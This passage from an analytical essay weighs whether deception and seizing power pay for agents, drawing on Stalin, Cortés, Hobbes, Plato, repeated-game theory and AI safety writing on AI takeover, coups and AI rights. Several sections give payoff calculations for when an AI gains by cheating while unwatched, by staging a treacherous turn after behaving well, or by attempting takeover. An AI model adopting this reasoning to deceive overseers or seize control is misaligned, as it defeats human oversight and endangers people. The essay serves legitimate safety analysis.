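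Stalin nearly lost his post as general secretary. Shortly before illness left him unable to speak, Lenin, the party's founder, dictated a note recommending Stalin's removal. Delegates heard the note in 1924, after Lenin's death, but two other leaders, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, feared Leon Trotsky more and helped Stalin stay. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin to defeat all three, and by the end of 1929 he had defeated Bukharin too. The police harassed the opposition, but Stalin beat his main rivals mostly with votes, dismissals and exile.

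Mass killing of party members came later. In December 1934 an assassin shot Sergei Kirov, the party chief in Leningrad. The government immediately issued a decree that sped up terrorism trials, abolished appeals, and required executions to follow at once. Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin confessed to invented crimes at public trials, and the state shot them. Police records for 1937 and 1938 list about 680,000 executions. Stalin also had two successive chiefs of the secret police shot.

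Stalin became far more cruel over time and still died in office in 1953, which counts against Machiavelli's view that a ruler whose cruelty grows can't stay in power. He may have lasted because he controlled the police and the party posts that any conspirators would have needed. It is hard to tell how much the killing helped him, since he had already beaten his rivals. It may have removed people who could have replaced him in a crisis, or it may have been mostly a waste caused by his suspicions. It also killed many experienced officers shortly before Germany invaded.

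Stalin's earlier period is better evidence that a clever person can use an institution for his own ends. Much of what Stalin did then was within the party's rules. An agent can gather power lawfully while it is weak and turn to villainy only when it is unlikely to fail. The harmless early stage of such a plan would look much like an ordinary career.

### Whom a ruler has to pay

In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that nobody rules alone, but one man can control 200 million people without the support of most of them. He needs only the support of the people who keep him in office, such as generals, police chiefs and party bosses. He has to keep them a little happier than a rival could, and he can pay for this with money he takes from everyone else.

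Supporters are cheaper if they are easy to replace. Suppose a ruler needs n supporters, chosen from a pool of N people who could do the job, and collects revenue of R a year. Each supporter expects ten more years of work and gets v a year if he stays loyal. A challenger can offer him a full share of the first year's revenue, R/n, for switching sides. But the challenger will choose supporters afresh once he is in power, so the switcher has only an n/N chance of earning v in each of the other nine years. In this stripped-down version of the theory, the lowest pay that keeps a supporter loyal is the v that solves

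10v = R/n + 9(n/N)v

With revenue of 100 million and a pool of 100,000 people, the results are as follows.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Chance that a switcher keeps his place | Lowest pay for each supporter | Total cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90,000 | 90% | 585 | 53 million |
| 50,000 | 50% | 364 | 18 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10,100 | 10 million |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1 million | 10 million |

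A ruler who needs 1,000 supporters can make them all rich and still keep 90% of the revenue. A ruler who needs 90,000 has to spend more than half of it on them, and each supporter gets so little that he might please them more by spending the money on shared roads and schools. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith think this explains why democratic leaders usually govern better than dictators, without assuming that they are better people.

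The theory fits Stalin's early career well, since the party was full of ambitious members who could replace any official who caused trouble. It also helps explain Plassey, where a few people the nawab needed decided they would do better under someone else. But it is hard to know how many supporters a real ruler needs, and people also obey out of fear or belief in the cause, as many of Stalin's officials did for both reasons.

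### Cortés and his allies

Hernán Cortés conquered the Aztec empire mostly with soldiers supplied by local allies. In April 1519 he landed in Mexico with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, without permission from the Spanish authorities. He destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. The empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés fought some local peoples and made allies of others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, warily received him in the city, and Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled through him.

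The Spanish governor of Cuba then sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left some of his men to guard the emperor, Moctezuma, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals in a surprise attack, and recruited the survivors. When he got back, the capital was in revolt. Moctezuma died during the revolt, and the Spaniards fought their way out at night in the summer of 1520, with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state hostile to the Aztecs, and organised a general uprising from there while smallpox spread across the country. By the final attack in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The capital fell in August. Cortés got an estate and a title, although the Spanish crown later took the government of Mexico away from him.

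In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses Cortés's conquest of Mexico to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. Cortés started with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan. He had steel armour, horses and guns, but Kokotajlo doesn't think these are enough to explain his success. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home. He guesses that the Spaniards also had more experience of conquest and the diplomacy that goes with it. They could tell which promises they could get away with breaking and which outrages people would put up with, while their opponents often misjudged them.

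Kokotajlo adds two more conquests from the same period. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised the emperor that he came in peace, and took him hostage when they met. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons. Kokotajlo thinks three such victories by men from the same small part of Europe are too many to explain by luck.

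Matthew Barnett, whose case for peaceful AIs appeared in the previous section, objected that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that it could not have reduced the strength of the American empires by more than about 90%. On that estimate, a small force that beat a society 10,000 times its size with the help of disease could still have beaten one 1,000 times its size without it, which is remarkable. But a society that loses 90% of its people may lose much more than 90% of its strength, because so many commanders and officials die that nobody can organise a defence. The order of events in Mexico partly supports both of them. Cortés captured Moctezuma before the epidemic, so smallpox can't explain that. But he then lost the city, and retook it only after smallpox had killed the next emperor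 and many of the defenders.

Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but removed it after reading three history books. In a talk later in 2020, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

The local allies are a bigger problem for his argument. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for years, had their own reasons to want Tenochtitlan destroyed, and saw the Spaniards as useful allies. It is at least as accurate to say that a coalition of local states overthrew the empire with Spanish help as to say that 1,000 Spaniards did. Cortés may also have been less cunning than he appears, since much of the evidence comes from the conquerors. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that their letters and memoirs presented an exploitative conquest as a just war. Cortés had defied his governor, so he had a strong reason to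 make the campaign look brilliant to the king.

Even so, the Spaniards, not the Tlaxcalans, ended up ruling Mexico. Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler played the constantly feuding Spaniards off against one another, and he thinks cunning is only part of the answer. Another part is probably that ships kept bringing more Spaniards from a homeland the local rulers couldn't reach, while disease kept killing the Spaniards' allies. An ally who is useful to everyone at the start can therefore end up in control if only that ally's position improves each year.

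Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover could look like a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and machines. In his scenario, the group with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are giving the orders and using the people who obey them to control those who don't. But an AI would lack some of the advantages that Cortés had. The Aztecs could not attack Spain, whereas people can switch off a data centre. Many people also already expect AIs to try something like this, while nobody could have warned Moctezuma about Cortés.

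### Ruthlessness in machines

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would have no scruples unless someone invents a way to give it some. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an imaginary conversation with an optimist, he uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

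An AI that could found a company and run it for years would need some way to find actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two serious candidates. One is that the AI is a consequentialist, meaning it wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. The other is that it imitates people, because its developers trained it to predict what a skilled human would do. He thinks today's chatbots get nearly all their ability from imitation, and that they mostly aren't ruthless because the people they imitate aren't. But he doesn't think imitation can take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so he thinks an AI that could invent whole new sciences without help would have to be a consequentialist.

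An AI that searches for whatever works will consider dishonest options too. If the goal is to make someone happy, drugging them is a solution. If the programmers punish lying, the AI learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes says that people who built such systems in the 2010s found this kind of behaviour all the time. Humans also search for what works, but he thinks evolution gave us social instincts that restrain us, and that nobody yet knows how to build an equivalent into a machine.

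This is mainly an argument that the AI would lack scruples, not that villainy would often work better for it than lawful means. In the comments, Byrnes points out that Stalin was only one person with human-level intelligence, yet he manoeuvred his way into control of 200 million people. But in the same comment he suggests that 100 AIs as able as Jeff Bezos could start companies and earn $25 trillion in 20 years. An AI with such a good lawful option would have much more to lose from a failed crime.

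Several commenters doubted that there are only two ways to become very capable. One pointed out that people learn a lot from being surprised, which is neither imitation nor a dangerous kind of consequentialism, and suggested that developers could keep training an AI's character while it learned. Byrnes answered that an AI that kept learning without human help would need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep. He thinks pursuing that standard would eventually outweigh any kindness the AI had learned from people.

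Another commenter thought sociopathy would be a bad strategy in the long run. If he only pretended to care about his friends and exploited them whenever he could get away with it, he would have fewer close friends, because people are good at reading each other and keeping two stories straight is hard work. He thought an AI's overseers could detect such deception even more easily, since they could watch everything it did and look inside it. Byrnes replied that keeping two stories straight is easy, and that we do it whenever we discuss both the plot of a television show and the actors in it. He thinks most of us find lying tiring because we aren't sociopaths. He also argued that a ruthless agent can recognize when a kind act is the best strategy and do it.

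That last reply fails if others can see the agent's motives and refuse to trust it. Byrnes accepts that tools for reading an AI's thoughts could matter, but he isn't optimistic about them. He expects they would reveal scheming, and that developers who retrained the AI from scratch would find scheming again. If developers used the readings to train the AI, they might just teach it to hide its thoughts.

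The same commenter argued that an AI will do better by following the rules if it rarely gets a chance to cheat in secret and the punishment is heavy enough. Suppose cheating gains 1 point if nobody notices and loses 20 if somebody does, and the overseers notice 10% of the time. An AI that cheats at every opportunity loses an average of 1.1 points per attempt, so the training favours honesty. But if the AI can tell when the overseers are watching, it can cheat the other 90% of the time without penalty. The training then rewards it for cheating only when it is unwatched, like the selective criminal at the start of this section.

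In a third objection, a commenter argued that other agents would recognise ruthless AIs and refuse to deal with them. The ruthless AIs might lie, cheat and do a lot of damage, but they would never gain enough power to defeat everyone who could cooperate. Byrnes replied that he expects every superintelligence to be ruthless, so there would be no honest ones to form such a group. He added that ruthless AIs could behave well for as long as it benefited them, and might cooperate with their own copies if they all wanted the same outcome. The commenter doubted that they would all want the same outcome, and also expected AIs to be good at working out how other AIs make decisions.

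Some readers thought Byrnes was too generous to humans, citing Caesar's campaigns in Gaul, the Belgian Congo and factory farming. He replied that someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies isn't a ruthless sociopath, but agreed that an AI could fall short of sociopathy and still treat people callously. This seems right. Cortés needed soldiers who were loyal to one another, but their loyalty didn't stop them from destroying a city. So the danger doesn't depend entirely on Byrnes's argument.

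### Rulers who no longer need people

Agathocles had to rely on soldiers, Clive on a general, and Stalin on officials and police. Any of them could have refused, as people in such positions sometimes do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this restraint by doing the work for which a would-be dictator now needs other people.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a government or company could replace staff with AIs that obey only him. Someone who helps build AI systems could secretly make them loyal to himself, and other institutions, including the army, might then use those systems without knowing. Or a few people could have sole access to AIs much better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion or designing weapons. The paper recommends that developers and governments agree on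 rules that stop AIs from helping with coups, let outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and prevent any single person from controlling the most capable systems.

In terms of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory, the number of human supporters a ruler needs would fall towards zero. Cutting his supporters from 1,000 to ten saves the ruler in the table almost nothing, because each of the ten can demand a hundred times as much, but cutting the last ten saves him the whole amount he pays them, if his AIs want nothing for themselves. He would also have less reason to keep the population healthy and educated, because he would no longer depend on their work and taxes.

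Replacing people with machines would take time. A ruler who starts replacing soldiers, engineers and officials before machines can do most of their work warns those who remain and gives them a reason to act. His opponents may also have capable AIs. And the theory assumes that he can trust the machines.

A comment on *AI-enabled coups* argues that this last assumption also makes a takeover by misaligned AI more likely. Someone who uses AIs to seize power has to trust them, and can't easily use humans to control them at the same time. If the AIs hand the power over to him, that is fairly good evidence that they are loyal. If they don't, he is in much the same position as Siraj ud-Daulah at Plassey, where commanders who had conspired against him led most of his army.

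## Long-run self-interest as a restraint

Clive's false treaty fooled Omichund, but it gave anyone who heard about it good reason to read Clive's next treaty carefully. People who often cheat will eventually need something from someone who knows what they did. Philosophers have long given this as a selfish reason to be honest, and game theorists later worked out when it holds.

### Hobbes and the Foole

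In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, chapter 15 of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) replies to an imaginary opponent he calls the Foole. Springborg (2010), in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, points out that the name comes from a psalm in which a fool says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole says that there is no such thing as justice and that, since everyone has to look after himself, it is reasonable to keep agreements only when that is to one's advantage. He is thinking above all of a prize so big that the winner no longer has to fear other people's disapproval or power, such as a kingdom won by treachery.

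Hobbes answers that a gamble likely to end in ruin is a bad decision even if it happens to succeed. He adds that without a government, nobody is strong or clever enough to survive alone, so everyone has to belong to a group. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can join a group and stay in it only as long as its members misjudge him, so his survival would depend on mistakes he can't reasonably count on.

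Hobbes separately argues that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed in seizing a throne, and that if he does, he teaches others to take it from him in the same way. Hobbes also doubts that clever people have much of an advantage in a fight. He says that people who consider themselves wise almost never win when they use force against people who distrust their own wisdom.

Hobbes's point about allies is a good one if the allies can tell whom they are dealing with. But a sensible Foole will hide his opinions, and a good liar can cause people's mistakes instead of waiting for them. He can also estimate how often people see through liars like him, and Hobbes gives no reason to think the odds are always too poor for deception to be worthwhile. The argument also depends on the Foole needing other people, and a machine that can run copies of itself may not need many.

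### The ring of Gyges

In Plato's *The Republic*, written some 2,000 years before Hobbes, a character called Glaucon describes a wrongdoer whom nobody could catch. Gyges, a shepherd serving the king of Lydia, takes a gold ring from a corpse and finds that turning it on his finger makes him invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help, and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that an honest man with such a ring would soon behave just like a dishonest one.

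Glaucon reports a common opinion that laws are a compromise. On this view, it is best to do wrong without being punished and worst to suffer wrong without being able to retaliate. Most people can't do the first or avoid the second, so they agree not to wrong each other. The same view holds that anyone strong enough to ignore this agreement would be mad to accept it.

He then describes a perfectly unjust man, who is as good at wrongdoing as a skilled doctor is at medicine. This man knows what he can get away with and attempts nothing else. If he makes a mistake, he can talk his way out, and he has money, friends and the strength to use force. Above all, he has an excellent reputation for honesty. Such a man would escape the punishment Hobbes describes, because every group wants him as a member.

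Glaucon doesn't believe any of this and wants Socrates to refute it. For much of the rest of the book, Plato has Socrates argue that a just person is happier, largely because wrongdoing puts a person's soul into disorder. That may be a good reason for a human to be honest, but a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips wouldn't care about the state of its soul unless it affected how many paperclips it made.

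No real agent has such a ring, and even Gyges needed the queen, who could have told someone. So how well self-interest restrains wrongdoers depends on how often they get caught and how much they care about what happens to them later.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two traders exchange goods by post, and each can send either what he promised or an empty box. If both send the goods, each gains 3. If both send empty boxes, each gains 1. If only one cheats, he gains 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, a trader gains more by cheating (5 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0). Two selfish traders who will never meet again therefore both cheat and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Being cleverer doesn't help the traders avoid this result, since it only helps them see that each gains more by cheating.

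It is different if they expect to go on trading. Suppose each sends the goods until the other cheats, and after that never trusts him again. A trader who cheats gains an extra 2 today but gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round. How much that matters depends on his discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a gain next round counts compared with the same gain now. His later losses are worth 2d/(1 − d) to him today. If T is the payoff for cheating an honest partner, R the payoff when both are honest, and P the payoff once trust has collapsed, honesty is at least as good as cheating when

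d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

A trader who cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one should stay honest. But the discount factor d also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. An AI might value future gains at 99% of present ones, but if there is a 50% chance that its owners will replace it before the next trade, its effective d is only 0.495, and it should cheat. If both traders know which round will be the last, the threat fails. They will cheat in that round whatever happens, so they have nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

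Patience also makes honesty possible but not certain. If each trader expects the other to cheat every time, neither gains by sending the goods, however patient they are. Game theorists have shown that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves both better off than permanent mistrust. Some of these arrangements are very unequal, with one trader getting most of the benefit and the other accepting this because the alternative is worse.

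### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked experts to write computer programs to play this game against one another, with the same payoffs. In his first tournament, 14 programs and one that moved at random played matches of 200 rounds. The simplest program, Tit for Tat, won. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport had written it to cooperate in the first round and then copy its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament. Tit for Tat won again, although many of the 62 entries were designed with it in mind.

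Tit for Tat won Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments without ever scoring more than its opponent in a single match. Its total was high because it cooperated profitably with so many programs. The top eight programs in the first tournament were all designed never to cheat first. Some of the more sophisticated programs cheated occasionally, but this provoked long runs of retaliation that lost them more points than they had gained.

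Axelrod then simulated a population in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out. One program that exploited weak opponents did well for about 200 generations. But once those opponents had disappeared, it could not compete with the cooperative programs and died out too. An exploiter that depends on easy victims may therefore look successful for a long time before it fails.

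These results support Hobbes, but the conditions favoured his argument. The programs could not hide what they had done, and none of them could destroy another or stop it from retaliating. They also had no allies. In a 2004 tournament marking the anniversary of Axelrod's work, a team from the University of Southampton entered dozens of programs that could recognise one another by their opening moves. Some of them let their partners cheat them in every round, which raised those partners to the top of the rankings. A group of AIs with the same goal could do something similar, since it wouldn't matter to them which one gained.

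### When cheating goes unnoticed

A dishonest trader may send watered-down oil instead of an empty box and hope that nobody notices. Suppose his partner discovers each cheat with probability q and never trusts him again after discovering one. Honesty then pays when

(T − R)(1 − d) ≤ dq(R − P)

The left side depends on what he gains by cheating today, and the right side on what he can expect to lose later. With the payoffs used so far, the chance of discovery must be at least (1 − d)/d.

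| Discount factor | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

A trader with a discount factor of 0.9 expects a total of 30 if he is always honest. If he always cheats and has a 5% chance of being discovered each time, he expects about 38, including what he earns after his partner finds out. If the chance is 20%, he expects about 24.

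The last row of the table gives the most support to the expectation that a very capable AI will behave well. An agent with a long future and many trades ahead of it should be honest even if it would get away with 98 cheats out of 100. But it may also be able to tell when cheating is unlikely to be discovered. Suppose that half of its chances to cheat carry a 1% risk of discovery and half carry a 40% risk. The average risk is about 20%, well above the 11% needed at a discount factor of 0.9, but an agent that can tell the two kinds apart should cheat whenever the risk is 1%. With Gyges's ring the risk is always zero, so no amount of concern for the future would give the agent a reason to be honest.

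The threat of permanent mistrust is also harder to carry out than it sounds, because it hurts the victim too. He would get 3 a round by forgiving the cheat and only 1 by refusing. A cheat with something valuable to offer can expect some forgiveness. The East India Company removed Mir Jafar partly because it suspected him of betraying it, then reinstated him when it needed him.

### A prize that lasts

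In the cases discussed so far, a cheat makes one quick gain and then suffers for it in every later round. An attempt to seize permanent control is different because the gain would be permanent too.

Suppose cooperation is worth 3 per period to an agent, control is worth 10 per period, and a failed attempt to take control leaves the agent with 0 forever. If d is the agent's discount factor, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and an attempt that succeeds with probability p is worth 10p/(1 − d). The 1/(1 − d) cancels out, so the attempt is the better choice when 10p > 3, which means a chance of success above 30%, however patient the agent is.

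If winning takes time, patience makes the attempt more attractive. Suppose the agent gets nothing during a struggle that lasts five periods. With a discount factor of 0.9, it needs a chance of success above 51% for the attempt to be worthwhile, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it needs only 32%, because it cares less about the wait.

Hobbes thought rebellion unreasonable because it will probably fail, but with these figures an attempt that fails two times out of three is still worth making. He could reply that nothing matters more to a person than staying alive, so a failure that ends in execution is much worse than 0. If it counted as −20 per period, the chance of success would have to exceed 77% for rebellion to be worthwhile. Most people do seem to value their lives this way, but the paperclip-maker wants to survive only so that it can make more paperclips.

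Hobbes's other argument, that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel, is stronger. Suppose that after each period in power there is a 20% chance that somebody overthrows the new ruler and leaves him with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, control is now worth about 36 in total and cooperation 30, so a takeover is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 84%. With a discount factor of 0.99, control is worth about 48 and cooperation 300, so the agent should not attempt a takeover even if success were certain. Long-run self-interest therefore works well as a restraint on an ordinary coup, which can be followed by another, but not on a takeover whose winner can permanently prevent further coups.

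### The treacherous turn

An agent whose chances of winning are improving may do best to wait. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the result a treacherous turn, in which a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and turns on them without warning once it is strong enough to win.

Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of seizing control now, but will have a 90% chance if it cooperates for ten periods first. The payoffs are again 3 per period for cooperation, 10 for control and 0 after failure.

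| Discount factor | Cooperate for ever | Attack now | Cooperate for ten periods, then attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 40 | 51 |

An impatient AI attacks at once and probably fails, which warns everyone else. A more patient one behaves perfectly for ten periods before attacking, so people watching it during that time learn nothing about what it will do. Similarly, the unjust man Glaucon describes in Plato's Republic has the best reputation for justice because he hides his injustice.

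Barnett mainly doubts the 90%, since he doesn't expect any single AI to become strong enough for a surprise takeover. One person who replied to him agreed that a global treacherous turn was not very likely, but thought it likely enough to deserve serious precautions. That seems right given the payoffs in the table, since an AI doesn't need to be anywhere near certain of winning for a takeover attempt to be worthwhile.

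Barnett also cited GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which he found more ethical than many people. He accepted that it could conceivably be faking, but thought the simpler explanation was that its training had worked. He was probably right about GPT-4. But a model with no chance of taking over would behave well whether it was sincere or waiting for an opportunity, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about a later model that could take over.

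Waiting is also risky for the AI. Its owners may replace it with a model that has different goals, or its rivals may improve faster than it does. An AI that expects either of these has to act early, when it is more likely to fail, or not act at all. So a treacherous turn requires an AI that expects to last long enough to become strong and to improve its position relative to everyone else.

### Giving AIs something to lose

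An AI has little reason to protect its reputation if it expects its owners to delete it soon. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose to change this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) by giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Like Barnett, they want AIs to have a worthwhile lawful way to pursue their goals.

Salib and Goldstein start from the present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch the first one off or retrain it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. Threatening the AI with extra punishments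 would hardly help, because it already expects to be switched off. A promise not to switch it off wouldn't be convincing either, because people would lose something by keeping it and could break it whenever they liked.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it wishes. For a single trade, Salib and Goldstein use the same payoffs as Axelrod, but they add a court that makes a cheater compensate the other side. Cheating an honest partner then brings 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from trading honestly, so honesty is the better choice even for strangers who will never meet again. No court could enforce a promise not to start a war, since the winner could abolish the court. But an AI that attacked would lose all its future trades. At 3 per trade, it would need only 1,667 trades to earn more than the 5,000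 it could get by attacking.

Their calculation leaves out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the agent discounts very little from one trade to the next. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 300 today, so no number of trades would match 5,000. The discount factor has to be above 0.9994. An AI that traded every hour would meet this condition even if it cared very little about next year, but one that traded once a year would almost never meet it.

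The model also assumes that an AI gets 5,000 in total no matter when it attacks, which implies that it loses everything it has already earned. A real AI might keep its earnings, and might have used some of them to become harder to defeat. If victory brought a permanent income instead of a single payment, the number of future trades would no longer determine whether attacking was worthwhile. A conqueror could tax the people it conquered or keep trading with them.

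Salib and Goldstein offer some evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have had less violence between the two groups. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, but it measured how people voted, and none of the participants could have won the conflict alone.

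The rights don't guarantee peace. If each side expects the other to trade, trading is best for both, but if either expects an attack, it should attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to be dangerous. Because people could exploit such AIs, paying them would be a costly and believable sign of good intentions.

AIs could use their wealth to gain power. In the earlier example, suppose these rights double the value of cooperation from 3 to 6. The chance of success that makes an attempt worthwhile then rises from 30% to 60%. But if the AI's new wealth also raises its chance of winning from 20% to 70%, it gains a reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI should keep its rights only if it doesn't build up the ability to harm people, and that fines should reflect how much a violation helps it escape control, even if nobody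 has been hurt yet. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI took over, which would make winning less valuable.

They think trade could remain worthwhile long after AIs are better than people at everything. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 of legal work, so she pays an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could spend more of its computing time on primes. But trade is only worthwhile for the AI if the people don't use up whatever it is short of. If the AI is short of energy, and people need more energy than a robot to do the same job, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

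Salib and Goldstein admit that their proposal fails for an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no loss or risk, or that no longer needs anything people can offer. They expect that only a very powerful AI would reach that point, and they intend the proposal for the wide range of less powerful AIs. Within that range, it is a sensible way to make honesty benefit the AI. But it gives the AI a reason to remain peaceful only while people can hurt it or offer something it needs.

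### Whether intelligence alone brings cooperation

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent is unlikely to see the benefits of cooperation and learn to cooperate just because it is highly intelligent. The paper uses "solipsistic" for AI that developers train and test as if the rest of the world did not react to it. Customers, competitors and governments change their behaviour when a powerful new system arrives, unlike a fixed exam, which stays the same as students get better at it.

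Trivedi and colleagues imagine three AI booking services in San Francisco in 2027 that make fake restaurant reservations to guarantee tables for their users. The restaurants' own AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices because demand seems high. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system has done its job well. The researchers think greater ability could make such failures worse, because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern in other people's behaviour, the sooner those people change what they do.

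They use "cooperation" in an unusual sense, to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. A society can fail at that even if none of its members has done anything seriously wrong. The AI in their title, in its extreme form, can predict everything except how others will respond to it. Clive and Cortés succeeded partly because they were good at predicting how others would respond to them. So the argument shows that an AI could be brilliant at solving problems and still lack a good understanding of other agents, but not that an AI with this understanding would refuse to cooperate.

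Trivedi and colleagues accept that competition can make AIs cooperative, but only if agents meet repeatedly, can recognise one another, and can punish those who cheat before too much damage is done. They point out that AIs often deal with others anonymously or through intermediaries, and that their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. An AI that can return under another name can cheat with little risk of punishment. Language models have learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but the experimenters had supplied all the conditions that cooperation needs.

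Even when conditions favor cooperation, agents may cooperate at someone else's expense. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating explicitly. In a repeated game, each seller can keep its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. The same threat of retaliation sustained cooperation among Axelrod's programs, but here the customers pay for the cooperation, and they are not players in the game.

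## Whether a bargain beats a fight

Even an agent with no reputation to protect has a reason to avoid fighting, because a fight destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. If both sides can guess how the fight would end, they could agree on roughly that outcome now and share what the fight would have destroyed. Barnett's claim that AIs would lose less by compromising than by going to war relies on this idea. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) works out when the idea holds and why states fight anyway.

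### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, disagree about how to divide territory worth 1. A has a 70% chance of winning a war, the winner would take all the territory, and fighting would do 0.1 worth of damage to each side. A therefore expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war, and B expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. These are their disagreement points, or what each side expects to get without an agreement. A should accept any share above 0.6. B should accept any share above 0.2, which leaves A less than 0.8. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to fighting.

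In general, if A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cause losses of cA to A and cB to B, both sides would prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB. The width of this range is cA + cB, so there is always some room for a deal if fighting causes any loss.

So we can't fully explain why a state fought a war by showing that it expected to gain. If A now holds half the territory, a war worth 0.6 is better for it than doing nothing, but a peaceful settlement worth 0.7 is better still. We also need to know what prevented that settlement.

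The result depends on three assumptions. There must be one true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it exactly. The sides must be able to divide what they are arguing over. And neither can enjoy gambling, so each must like half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all of it. Fearon thinks few leaders have broken this last condition, with Hitler a possible exception. The paperclip-maker meets it too, since it would be equally happy with half the prize or the gamble.

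The deal can still be unfair to the weaker side. A gets at least 0.6 because it could start a war, and if the territory rightfully belongs to B, A is extorting that share from B. So in this model, a clever villain has a good reason to threaten people instead of attacking them, but not a reason to give up villainy.

### Secrets and bluffs

Rational states still fight partly because each knows things the other doesn't. In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100 and can fight over it at a cost of $20 each. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight and won't accept less, so no division satisfies both. They can't both be right, and if they shared what they knew, they should agree on each side's chances. But each side wants a good deal as well as peace, so it has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

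In 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could defeat Japan and refused to make any real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better spies and knew how much its own army had improved. It would have gained by convincing the Russians of this, but they had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

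A side may also choose to risk war when it doesn't know how much a war would cost the other side. Suppose A makes a single final demand, again with a 70% chance of winning a war and a cost of 0.1. A thinks a war is equally likely to cost B 0.05 or 0.25. B would let A have up to 0.75 in the first case and 0.95 in the second. If A demands 0.75, it is certain to get that amount. If A demands 0.95, it gets that half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 0.6 to it, for an average of 0.775. So A does better on average by demanding 0.95, even though this has a 50% chance of starting a war. A can't learn B's cost by asking, because B would answer 0.05 in either case to keep A's demand low.

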